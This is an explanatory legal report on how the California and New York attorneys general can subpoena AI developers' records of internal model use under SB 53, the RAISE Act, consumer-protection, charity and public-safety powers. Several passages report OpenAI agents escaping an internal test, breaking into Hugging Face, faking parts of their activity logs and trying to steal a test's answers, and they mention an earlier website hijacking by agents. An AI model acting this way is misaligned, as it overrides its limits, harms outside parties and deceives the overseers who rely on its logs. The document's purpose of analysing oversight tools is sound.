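# Investigative Subpoena Powers of the California and New York Attorneys General over AI Companies

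## How an investigative subpoena works, and what records of internal AI use are

An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state. The office represents the state in court and can bring civil suits against companies for deceiving customers, fixing prices or breaking a state statute while doing business. Voters elect the attorney general in both California (currently Rob Bonta) and New York (currently Letitia James).

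An investigative subpoena is a written demand for documents, answers or testimony that an attorney general issues during an investigation, before anyone has filed a lawsuit. State law allows these demands because the attorney general usually needs evidence before suing, and the company holds most of it. Many states call the same instrument a civil investigative demand, or CID, when the matter is not criminal. *State Attorney General Civil Investigative Demands* (2023), by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes it as a form of pre-litigation discovery that most consumer protection laws allow. These general laws cover AI companies as well as businesses such as car dealers.

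A developer, meaning a company that trains advanced AI models, also tests those models, does research with them and has them write code, all out of customers' sight. This internal use can go on for months before a model goes on sale, or without the model ever being sold. Outsiders have little chance of noticing when something goes wrong. Whether an attorney general can use an investigative subpoena to compel a developer to hand over its records of internal use depends on each state's law, but the basic process is much the same across the country.

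### What a demand can ask for

Washington State's statute on civil investigative demands gives the attorney general the usual options, which are to require a person to produce documents, answer written questions, give oral testimony, or do any combination of these.

A document demand covers records that already exist, such as emails, spreadsheets or server logs, and generally does not oblige the company to create anything new. A written question, called an interrogatory, requires the company to compose an answer, normally under oath. For example, there may be no document showing how many copies of an unreleased model were running on a given day, but an interrogatory requires someone at the company to work it out. In investigative testimony, the attorney general's lawyers question a witness in person and under oath, without a judge present, while a court reporter or camera records the session.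 Testimony is slow and expensive for everyone, but it is the only one of these tools that lets the lawyers ask follow-up questions on the spot.

The attorney general's office typically signs an investigative subpoena itself. The company then gathers its own documents and can object before handing anything over. People often confuse this with a search warrant, which a judge signs in advance on a showing of probable cause, and which allows officers to enter the premises and take what it describes.

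An investigative subpoena resembles discovery in a lawsuit, which uses the same document requests and questions. But discovery requires a lawsuit, both sides can use it, a judge supervises it, and the complaint defines what is relevant. Only the investigating agency can use an investigative subpoena, and it can do so before any complaint is filed, even if none ever is. *Gone Fishing?*, a 2020 paper by the California state lawyer Alexander Calero, makes this distinction and reports that courts have compared the power to that of a grand jury, which gathers evidence to find out whether anyone has broken the law.

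An investigative subpoena belongs to one investigation of one subject, and the access it gives ends when that investigation closes. A standing right of inspection, such as bank examiners have, continues from year to year. Examiners can repeatedly inspect the books of a bank they do not suspect of anything, because the law makes inspection a condition of running a bank.

### From service to contempt

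The process begins with service, the formal delivery of the demand. Louisiana's *RS 22:1931.10* allows a sheriff or a certified investigator to deliver a demand to a company based in the state, and gives the company at least twenty days to respond. The demand must also describe each class of documents specifically enough for someone to identify them. In Washington, it must name the statute at issue and the alleged violation. A request for "everything about internal AI use" would probably be too vague under a rule like Louisiana's, while a request for the access logs of a named model between two dates should be specific enough.

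Once a company receives the subpoena, it has to preserve anything the subpoena might cover. Systems that run AI models can produce enormous logs, which companies commonly set to delete automatically after some weeks or months, so engineers have to find those settings and turn them off. A company that lets the logs be deleted risks a court presuming that they were damaging, and deliberate destruction can be a crime.

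The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises recipients to negotiate a subpoena's scope before producing anything, in *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* (National Law Review, 2026). Recipients might ask for narrower search terms, production in phases, redactions, anonymized data, or a limit on whose files the company must search. An attorney general has reason to agree to some of these requests, since getting fewer documents soon may be more useful than getting many after a court fight.

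If the two sides cannot settle an issue, the company objects in writing. It might argue that the demand is too broad, that it covers confidential legal advice, or that the attorney general has no authority over the subject. Companies that object often still hand over part of the material.

If the company refuses, one side has to go to court, and states differ on which. The attorney general can file a petition to enforce, which asks a judge to order the company to obey. The company can file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the demand. According to Law360's *Methods For Challenging State Civil Investigative Demands* (2026), clients who receive a demand always first ask some version of how to quash it.

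Refusing a subpoena without challenging it in court can be risky. *Recent Decisions on CID Enforcement*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), describes a Massachusetts example. During the COVID-19 pandemic, USiDG, a subcontractor, spent state money meant for protective gear and delivered almost none of it. The Massachusetts attorney general demanded information and a video deposition. USiDG declined both by letter and filed nothing in court, although state law allowed it to ask a judge to set the demand aside. The attorney general then sued to enforce the demand. NAAG recounts that the court cited earlier Massachusetts decisions under which a company cannot leave the next legal step to the attorney general merely by announcing that it will not comply. But the attorney general did not win outright at that stage, because the court's jurisdiction was in dispute and it first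 allowed more fact-finding on the company's connections with Massachusetts.

A judge who hears such a dispute can enforce the demand, narrow it or reject it. Attorneys general sometimes lose, as Michigan's did after petitioning for investigative subpoenas against a drug manufacturer. An appeals court held that the office could not issue them because the federal Food and Drug Administration regulated the company's conduct. In California, Calero notes, either side can challenge an enforcement order in the appeals court. A company faces contempt only if it defies a court's order. The penalty is usually fines that grow until the company complies and, in rare cases, jail for a responsible individual.

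Lawyers call such a demand "not self-executing", meaning that ignoring it carries no penalty until a court orders compliance. A company that misses the deadline has not yet disobeyed a judge, and the attorney general cannot fine it or send officers to collect the files. In California, according to Calero, a public body cannot enforce its own subpoenas and must ask the superior court, the state's trial court, to do so.

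That general rule has qualifications. Kelley Drye warns that in some states noncompliance can bring a monetary penalty or contempt, and that being unresponsive at the start can make the rest of the investigation more adversarial. The US Supreme Court also held in April 2026, in a constitutional case about a nonprofit's donors, that an outstanding demand can cause legal harm before any court enforces it. For an investigator, the rule's main drawback is delay. A developer that fights a demand through an appeal could well have retired the model in question before anyone outside the company reads its logs.

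### What the AI statutes already require

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as rewritten by *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), both directly address internal use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main duties in both states fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks and that covers internal use. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment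 of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation in California, and for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York.

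Neither statute lets the attorney general inspect a developer's internal AI use directly. The state receives a summary written by the developer, which in California goes to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 expressly allows that office to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with other state agencies, but it has no matching clause for the internal-use summaries. In New York, by contrast, a new office within the Department of Financial Services can share the summaries with other government bodies, must consider sending them to the attorney general, and may write rules that require more reporting. The public does not see the summaries. According to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from SB 53's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

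Analysts disagree about how well the state can verify any of it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a design in which companies manage their own risks while government bodies get the power to test their claims, but adds that California still has to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statutory text favors the second view. A developer violates SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, but the act contains no audit or inspection clause through which the state could discover the violation.

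In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that a state emergency official told lawmakers the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most categories in the law's definition of a reportable incident require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but it excludes behavior during a test designed to provoke it. Outside investigators examined the attack, but OpenAI decided what they could see. They reviewed an 18-day period and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

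California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include mandatory independent testing, but they are not yet law. In New York, James announced on November 17, 2026 a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). For now, an attorney general in either state who wants the records behind a summary must use older, general powers. Both statutes allow this because they preserve rights and remedies under existing law.

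### Records that would show internal use

Access and usage logs are the most basic records of internal AI use. They show who or what ran a model, when, and with which permissions. One example is the activity logs of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local, citing the research nonprofit METR, reported that the agents had faked parts of these logs, so an investigator would want other evidence to check such logs against.

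Records of internal AI use might include monitoring records, which are the alerts and reviewers' notes produced when a company watches what its agents do. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, well before the window that outside investigators examined. The alert that first flagged that activity and anything staff wrote in response would be monitoring records, and probably revealing ones.

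Internal test results include scores, transcripts of test runs and the risk assessments that staff build on them. In the same episode, they would include the scored results of the cybersecurity test whose answers the agents were trying to steal. An incident report is the company's own account of something that went wrong. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. If the company wrote an internal report on that incident, it would be an obvious document to request. It would likely contain far more than the report to the state that SB 53 prescribes, which covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved.

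Deployment approvals show who decided that a model was safe enough to use. A typical one might be a memo in which a research director and a safety lead agree to give every engineer access to an unreleased model. Both statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a subpoena that used that definition would not cover any rollout inside the company. The safety framework provisions avoid this problem by referring separately to a decision to use a model "extensively internally", and a carefully drafted subpoena would do the same.

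Staff safety complaints may be the quickest way for an attorney general to find a specific problem. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees who work on serious safety risks, and to give each person who complains a monthly update on the company's inquiry. These records could include, for example, an engineer's message that someone had switched off the monitoring of a group of agents over a weekend, followed by three months of updates. The RAISE Act creates no such channel.

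Board papers are the agendas, briefings and minutes that go to a company's directors. SB 53 also adds to these records by requiring the developer to share those complaints and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the complaint accuses. A quarterly briefing that included the engineer's message would help establish what the directors knew about the monitoring gap and when.

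## The California attorney general's investigative powers

In 1945 the California Legislature gave the head of every state department the power to issue investigative subpoenas. The attorney general has this power as head of the state's Department of Justice, under sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code. It is called the section 11181 power, after the section that lists what a department head may demand, and it is the office's main tool for getting a company's records before a lawsuit. Two narrower powers cover advertising claims and charities. The charity power matters a good deal for OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company.

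### Which matters the attorney general may investigate

Government Code section 11180 lets a department head investigate "business activities and subjects under the jurisdiction of the department", violations of law, and other matters that a statute assigns. The Department of Justice has an unusually wide jurisdiction because the attorney general is one of the officials who can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices by businesses of every kind. The department can therefore investigate a suspected UCL violation by any company, including an AI developer.

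The California Supreme Court accepted the attorney general's use of these sections in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), a competition case. The Legislature evidently thought the attorney general could also use them in UCL investigations. In 1977 it let district attorneys use the power in those investigations, and it said it was giving them the powers the attorney general already had "as a head of a department".

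Section 11180 does not require the attorney general to have prior evidence of a violation, but the investigation must concern something the office has authority over. An inquiry into whether one developer misled its customers about safety testing would easily meet that requirement. A survey of how the whole industry uses AI internally would be harder to justify, unless the attorney general could connect it to a law the office enforces.

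Under section 11180.5, the attorney general can also ask other agencies of California, another state or the federal government to assist an investigation, if its subject is reasonably related to their own work. These agencies can see the documents if they agree to keep them confidential. Their help could be useful in an AI case, since few government lawyers can read the logs of a thousand AI agents and tell which entries matter.

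### What section 11181 allows

Section 11181 allows the attorney general to subpoena witnesses, documents and "tangible things", send interrogatories and take testimony under oath. Anything the office demands must be "pertinent or material" to the investigation. The section uses the definition of a writing in the state's Evidence Code, which covers almost any recorded communication or representation, however the company stores it. Access logs, chat messages between engineers and transcripts of test runs would qualify.

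Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a harder case. The attorney general could argue that a file of weights is a writing or that the drive holding it is a tangible thing. The developer would reply that the file reveals little about how staff used the model and that a leak could be disastrous. Logs would usually be more useful to an investigator who wants to know what happened inside the company.

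The attorney general cannot use section 11181 to order new experiments. But an interrogatory could require a developer to state whether it ever tested if a model would disable its own monitoring and, if not, who decided against testing.

Section 11181 also lets the attorney general "inspect and copy" a developer's records, but the office can get records under these sections only by consent or subpoena, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 761* (2023), an analysis of a bill that Bonta sponsored. The bill would have given the attorney general physical access to company records in civil rights investigations. The committee called that power "unprecedented", and the bill's author offered to restore the requirement of consent or a subpoena. The bill still failed in February 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 761* (2023).

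Section 11181 allows the attorney general to share evidence of unlawful activity with prosecutors and enforcement agencies in California, other states and the federal government. The recipient must agree to the same confidentiality terms, and section 11183 imposes criminal penalties on officers who leak. Bonta could, for example, give a developer's incident reports to New York's attorney general if both offices were investigating the same conduct, and New York would not have to litigate separately to get them.

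### Serving the subpoena

Section 11182 allows the attorney general to delegate the power to issue subpoenas to officers of the department. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 09-902* (2011) interprets this as covering only the office's own staff. An outside agency could help draft questions about a model's training but could not issue the subpoena.

Section 11184 requires the office to serve a subpoena in the same way as the summons that begins a lawsuit. Investigators often do not know which employee to question, so the section also lets them address the subpoena to the company and describe the topics. The company must then produce the people most qualified to speak about those topics, and these witnesses must testify to what the company knows or can reasonably find out. A developer asked how it monitors agents overnight therefore could not comply by sending only someone from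 the press office.

The rules on location favor the attorney general more for documents than for testimony. Under section 11185, any company that does business in California can be required to deliver documents to a county where the attorney general has an office, even if the company has no office in the state. To take testimony from a company with no California office, the attorney general's lawyers may have to travel to within 75 miles of the company's office. A company with a California office generally has to provide its witnesses in the county of its main California office, or within 150 miles of it.

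### From refusal to contempt

If a company refuses to comply, the attorney general can petition the superior court under section 11187. The petition must state that the office gave proper notice, that it served the subpoena or questions as the law requires, and that the company failed and refused to comply. Section 11186 gives jurisdiction to the court in the county where the investigation is under way, or where the subpoena requires the company to testify or produce documents.

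A company that objects to an attorney general's subpoena must state its objection. Under section 11187, a court decides the objection "exclusively" in a proceeding that the department head brings, so the company cannot use this procedure to file its own motion to quash and must wait for the petition to enforce. USiDG, the Massachusetts contractor that objected by letter and then did nothing, would have followed the normal procedure in California. But state procedure does not prevent a company from bringing a constitutional claim in federal court.

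The attorney general chooses when to ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and a company cannot get an early ruling from the state court on its own initiative. But a company that is willing to wait can object to the subpoena and leave the attorney general to go to court.

After the attorney general files the petition, section 11188 requires the court to order the company to appear and explain its refusal. If the court finds that the department head "regularly issued" the subpoena, it must order the company to comply, and disobeying that order is contempt. If the evidence or witness is outside California, the court can also issue letters rogatory, which are formal requests for help from a court elsewhere.

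Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in support of SB 761 that objections and court procedures sometimes prolonged civil rights matters by more than a year. He was arguing for a wider power, and those cases often involve police or juvenile records with their own protections, so the same delay may not apply to AI companies. Still, AI developers have plenty of money for lawyers to contest subpoenas. The Senate committee reported the sponsors' view that the attorney general's office nearly always gets the information eventually.

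The last few sections are less important here. Section 11189 also allows questioning by petition to the superior court in Sacramento, including of people who live outside California. An investigator might use it to question a former safety researcher who has moved to Texas. Section 11190 lets parties to a departmental hearing call witnesses, and section 11191 covers witnesses' fees and mileage.

### Local prosecutors with the same power

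Business and Professions Code section 16759 gives the attorney general's subpoena powers to the district attorney of any county for suspected violations of the UCL and two competition laws. *Assembly Bill No. 2766* (2022) extended them, for the UCL only, to three kinds of local government lawyer:

- the city attorney of any city with more than 750,000 people
- the county counsel, or chief civil lawyer, of any county that contains such a city
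- the city attorney of a combined city and county, which in California means San Francisco

A developer based in San Francisco could therefore receive investigative subpoenas from the attorney general, the district attorney and the city attorney. Google, whose headquarters is in Santa Clara County, could also receive one from that county's counsel, because the county includes a city as large as San Jose. Napa's county counsel, whose question led to the 2011 opinion, still lacks the power because Napa County has no city near that size.

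Local prosecutors must reasonably believe that there may have been a violation, a condition that section 11180 does not impose on the attorney general. A recipient also has a broader right to challenge a subpoena from a city attorney or county counsel. It may file a motion to quash if it has served its objections and discussed them with the office that issued the subpoena, and the two cannot agree. The Legislature did not extend this right to subpoenas from district attorneys.

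### Asking an advertiser for proof

Under Business and Professions Code section 17508, the attorney general can also request in writing that a company provide evidence of the facts behind its advertising claims. The company must comply if it does business in California and advertises to consumers there. The director of consumer affairs, district attorneys, city attorneys and county counsels can make the same request, though local officials must notify the attorney general first. Customers and competitors cannot make these requests. The Legislature added county counsels through *SB 1130* (2016) and has not amended the section since.

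The official must make the request within a year of the last day the company made the claim. If the company does not substantiate the claim within a reasonable time, the official can ask a court to stop or change the claim, or can publish information about why it is misleading, with due care for trade secrets. In a lawsuit over the claim, the official who sues still has the burden of proof.

Suppose a developer advertises a chatbot to consumers by claiming that "humans watch every test of our most capable models". Under section 17508, the attorney general could ask for the facts behind that claim, and an honest answer would probably have to include internal monitoring records. The section is therefore a fairly direct route to a company's internal records, but only when the developer has advertised a claim that those records bear on.

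A demand under section 17508 is also easier to satisfy than a subpoena. The company chooses the evidence for its claim, so it could supply records of tests that humans watched and omit a test that nobody watched. Many safety promises appear in research posts or policy documents, which may not count as advertising to consumers. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attorney general filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the state alleges that the company assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Whether the attorney general could have used section 17508 to test that assurance depends on where OpenAI made it and to whom, a question that a subpoena for the monitoring records would have avoided.

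### Supervision of charities

Government Code section 12598 gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in California and protecting charitable assets. Section 12588 allows the office to investigate a charity's "transactions and relationships" to find out whether it is carrying out the purposes in its founding documents. The attorney general can order the charity, its trustees or any "other person" to testify under oath and produce papers.

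Section 12589 gives such an order the force of a subpoena. The attorney general must send or deliver it at least 14 days before the person has to appear, whereas sections 11180 to 11191 set no minimum notice. Anyone aggrieved by the order can ask the superior court to change or suspend it, without waiting for the attorney general to go to court.

Corporations Code section 5250 goes further by making a nonprofit public benefit corporation "subject at all times to examination" by the attorney general, to check whether it has departed from its purposes. Of these powers, it is the closest to a bank examiner's standing right of inspection. It probably does not cover OpenAI's nonprofit, which is a Delaware corporation, because section 5250 is part of the law on nonprofits formed in California. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between OpenAI and the attorney general relies instead on the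 Government Code, which covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

The charity power gives the attorney general another ground for investigating OpenAI. An investigation under the UCL must concern a possible unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Under section 12588, the attorney general can investigate whether the nonprofit is pursuing its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. If OpenAI's managers hid from the nonprofit's directors that agents had escaped a test, this might not deceive any customer, but it would bear directly on whether the nonprofit was supervising the company it controls.

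The attorney general can also send the order to any "other person", including the for-profit company, and so obtain files beyond the nonprofit's own. OpenAI could object that raw access logs provide little evidence of whether a charity is keeping to its purposes, and that section 12588 mostly lists financial papers. The attorney general would have a stronger case for demanding briefings to the nonprofit's directors, or the incident reports used in those briefings. A director who lives in another state could be difficult to question, because the section provides for people to appear in the county where they live or are found.

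### What the 2025 OpenAI terms added

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization, a change in its ownership structure that turned its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, Fortune (2025) reported, and received a stake of about 26 percent, worth about $130 billion according to CalMatters. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced that Bonta had investigated the plans for a year and a half. The memorandum set the terms on which he agreed not to object.

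Several terms cover the company's safety decisions. When the for-profit's directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how models are developed and deployed safely, and can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all of the for-profit's board meetings and receives any information on AI safety that its directors get. These terms strengthen the argument that internal testing is the charity's business, and the committee should therefore hold records worth requesting.

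The attorney general also gained some regular access. Senior people from the for-profit must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, to provide "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. OpenAI must promptly provide the contract that sets out the safety committee's approval rights, and give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control or a change to the for-profit's mission. The attorney general can demand further information about those changes and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar promise of advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI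 recapitalization* (2025).

The memorandum does not give the attorney general a general right to inspect OpenAI's records. The right to demand information applies to the listed corporate changes, which do not include a model breaking out of a test. The attorney general's staff could ask about such an escape at a quarterly meeting, but they would need a subpoena or a charity order to obtain the logs. Both remain available under the memorandum because the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

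Critics doubt that the nonprofit is overseeing the company closely enough. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, acknowledged that the safety committee had used its authority. Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. But the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and it could not tell whether anyone had informed the committee of the test failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general could settle that last point by ordering the committee to produce its briefings from May to July 2026.

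Bonta's November lawsuit names the Foundation as a defendant but relies on the UCL and public nuisance law rather than charity law. OpenAI responded that it had shared information with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The attorney general cannot use the charity power in the same way to investigate a developer that has no charity in its structure, because the developer has no charitable purpose to betray and holds no charitable assets to protect. The term "public benefit corporation" can be confusing because it means a charity or similar body in California's nonprofit law, but in Delaware it means a for-profit company that has committed itself to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. That commitment alone does not bring a Delaware-type developer under charity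 supervision.

If a developer set up a foundation to give away money, the attorney general could examine the foundation's grants and its dealings with the developer, including whether the developer had misused the foundation's funds. But the attorney general would have little reason to demand the developer's test logs if the foundation had no say over how the developer tests its models.

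## The New York attorney general's investigative powers

New York's attorney general can issue investigative subpoenas under several statutes, each covering a different kind of wrongdoing. The broadest is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which dates from 1956 and lets the office investigate and sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. The office often cites it together with section 349 of the General Business Law, the state's main consumer protection statute, which became much broader in February 2026. The attorney general can also hold inquiries into public safety if the governor agrees, and can investigate securities fraud under the Martin Act of 1921. These last two powers do not require a deceived consumer, which makes them useful for investigating AI that a company uses only internally.

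### Fraud and illegality under section 63(12)

Section 63(12), as published in Justia's *General Duties* (2025), defines fraud to include any "deception, misrepresentation, concealment, suppression, false pretense, false promise", along with schemes to defraud and unconscionable contract terms. The attorney general does not have to prove that the defendant meant to deceive or that the victim justifiably relied on the lie, as a plaintiff in an ordinary fraud suit must. In *People v Trump*, Justice Peter Moulton (2025) applied the usual test of whether a statement had "the capacity or tendency to deceive" or created an atmosphere conducive to fraud.

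Section 63(12) defines fraud to include concealment and suppression, so it covers omissions. A developer that published good safety test results but left out that its agents had altered the logs could have committed fraud, even if every published number was correct and nobody at the company intended to mislead anyone.

The conduct must also be repeated or persistent, but both terms are broad. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so one misleading announcement to a million subscribers is enough. "Persistent" includes any fraud or illegality that continues. If a developer misled one business partner about one escaped agent and corrected the record a week later, the attorney general would struggle to call the conduct repeated, unless the developer had given the same false assurance in several quarterly reports.

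Section 63(12) doesn't list illegal acts, so to show illegality the attorney general must prove that the company broke another law. In the case against Donald Trump's company, the office relied on crimes in New York's Penal Law, including falsifying business records and insurance fraud. It did so in a civil case, where Moulton would require it to prove only that the violations more likely than not occurred. From January 2027, the office could probably use the RAISE Act in the same way if a developer repeatedly ignored its own safety framework.

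The attorney general must identify a possible deception or a law the company may have broken. In 2014 the office subpoenaed an employee of the energy drink company Monster Beverage who oversaw its student promoters. In *Matter of Monster Beverage Corp. v Schneiderman*, Justice Debra James (2017) found that marketing the drinks to young people was not enough to justify the subpoena, since selling the drinks was legal and the office had not identified a false statement. She upheld the subpoena only because the office also suspected the company of encouraging students to mix the drinks with alcohol, and the federal Food and Drug Administration did not recognize caffeinated alcoholic drinks as safe. A subpoena that cited only the general danger of running powerful models in secret would have the same weakness as most of the Monster subpoena.

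Section 63(12) lets the attorney general gather evidence, determine the facts and serve subpoenas under the Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR), the state's code of civil procedure. Read literally, the section grants these powers only in connection with a court application, but New York courts regularly enforce the subpoenas before any lawsuit. The powers also continue after the attorney general sues, so a developer the office has sued could receive investigative subpoenas on top of ordinary discovery requests. Section 63(12) does not mention written questions, which California's section 11181 expressly allows.

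### Whether the fraud must harm the public

New York's highest court has not yet decided whether section 63(12) covers private deals in which nobody complains. The answer matters for internal use because the parties a developer might mislead about its testing are often other companies, such as the cloud provider that rents it chips or the insurer that covers it against cyberattacks.

The question arose when Attorney General Letitia James sued Trump, his company and several of its executives in 2022. The suit alleged that they had inflated the value of Trump's properties in financial statements given to lenders and insurers. James had begun investigating after Trump's former lawyer, Michael Cohen, described the practice to Congress. Her office reviewed millions of pages of documents and interviewed more than 65 witnesses before suing. The defendants argued that the lenders were sophisticated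 institutions that had made money and never complained. A trial judge found the defendants liable and ordered them to pay about $464 million, including interest.

In August 2025 the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, threw out the payment but left the finding of liability in place. Its five judges wrote three opinions, none with a majority, but four agreed that the attorney general had the power to bring the case.

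Moulton and one colleague accepted that the attorney general must show a "public nexus" and concluded that the state's interest in an honest marketplace provided one. They reasoned that a lender may stay quiet because suing costs too much or because it profits from the deal. They added that fraud that suits both sides can still spread through a market, and cited the collapse of mortgage-backed securities before the Great Recession. They also doubted that the lenders had escaped harm. A Deutsche Bank manager had testified that getting the principal back did not show whether the bank had been properly compensated for its risk.

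Justice John Higgitt, writing for two judges, wanted a new trial for other reasons but found nothing in the law's text or history that limited it to protecting consumers. Courts had already applied it to fraud against patients, tenants, jobseekers and authors. Justice David Friedman would have dismissed the case because, in his view, the deals did not affect the public. He warned that such a broad reading would encourage attorneys general to choose targets for political reasons.

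Friedman has a point that Moulton's test excludes very little. If market honesty is a sufficient public interest, it is hard to think of a business fraud in New York that would fail the test. But the text of section 63(12) supports the other four judges, since it does not mention consumers or require anyone to have lost money.

Both sides have taken the case to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, according to its February order in *People etc. by Letitia James, etc. v Donald J. Trump* (2026). In April, Trump asked the court to vacate the finding of liability, citing Cohen's later claim that he felt "compelled and coerced" to give the testimony James wanted (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Appeals Civil Fraud Ruling, Cites His Ex-Lawyer Cohen*, 2026). Trump's lawyers argue that the state had previously used section 63(12) only against fraud that deceived and harmed consumers widely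 (Simpson, *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*, 2026). Attorneys general from 17 states, including California's Rob Bonta, filed a brief supporting New York. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Joins Amicus Brief Supporting State's Right to Seek Accountability* (2026) defends their role in policing fraud even in private deals between sophisticated parties. The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

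A ruling for Trump would probably damage the office's lawsuits more than its subpoenas. An investigator can seldom know whether a developer's false assurance to an insurer also reached the public without seeing the developer's records, and finding out is a good reason to subpoena those records.

### Section 349 and the FAIR Business Practices Act

Until 2026, section 349 banned only deceptive practices, and courts applied it only to conduct aimed at consumers. The Court of Appeals held in *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995) that a plaintiff had to show an effect on consumers at large, which excluded private contract disputes between companies. A developer that misled only its cloud provider would therefore have had a good defense under section 349.

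Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Fostering Affordability and Integrity Through Reasonable (FAIR) Business Practices Act on December 19, 2025, according to Sheppard's *New York Enacts Fair Business Practices Act Expanding State Consumer Protection Law*. The amended law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), took effect on February 17, 2026. It bans unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones, and it allows the attorney general to sue "regardless of whether or not that act or practice is consumer-oriented". A new statement of purpose, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 348* (2026), adds that the attorney general's responsibility extends to protecting businesses and nonprofits.

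A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes substantial injury, or is likely to
- the injured person could not reasonably have avoided it
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it

Injury to people other than consumers counts. If a developer's agents broke into another company's servers during a test, that company could be the injured party even if it had never bought anything from the developer. The developer could reply that the research had benefits, or that one accident is not a "practice". The second reply looks weak because the statute bans unfair "acts" as well as "practices".

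The ban on abusive practices is less likely to apply to internal use. It covers a business that materially interferes with a person's ability to understand the terms of a product or service, or that takes unreasonable advantage of a person's ignorance, weak position or trust. It mostly concerns how a company treats the people it deals with. It might protect an enterprise customer that relied on a developer to act in its interests, but probably not a stranger whose servers an AI agent attacked.

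Section 349 authorizes subpoenas in connection with "any proposed action or proceeding", so the attorney general can issue them before filing a lawsuit. Before suing, the office must normally give the company five business days to explain in writing why the office should not sue. Compliance with federal rules that cover the practice is a complete defense. Private plaintiffs can still sue under section 349 only over deception, not on the new grounds.

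### Public safety inquiries under section 63(8)

Section 63(8) of the Executive Law allows the attorney general to "inquire into matters concerning the public peace, public safety and public justice". The attorney general does not need to suspect fraud or any other violation of law. This power fits the danger of an out-of-control AI system more naturally than any of the office's others. The attorney general could ask how a developer supervises agents that can attack other companies' computers, even if the developer had made no public promise about them.

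The attorney general cannot begin such an inquiry without the governor's approval, and must hold one if the governor directs it. A governor who wanted AI developers to invest in New York might refuse approval or grant it only after a disaster. The attorney general can hire deputies for the inquiry, but the governor must approve their pay and the Legislature must provide the money. Each deputy running the inquiry must write a detailed weekly report, and the governor gets a copy.

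In 2021 the office used section 63(8) to investigate sexual harassment allegations against Governor Andrew Cuomo, whose own office had to make the referral. Attorney General Letitia James appointed outside lawyers to run that inquiry. In an AI inquiry, the office could use the same power to bring in people who know how to read agents' logs.

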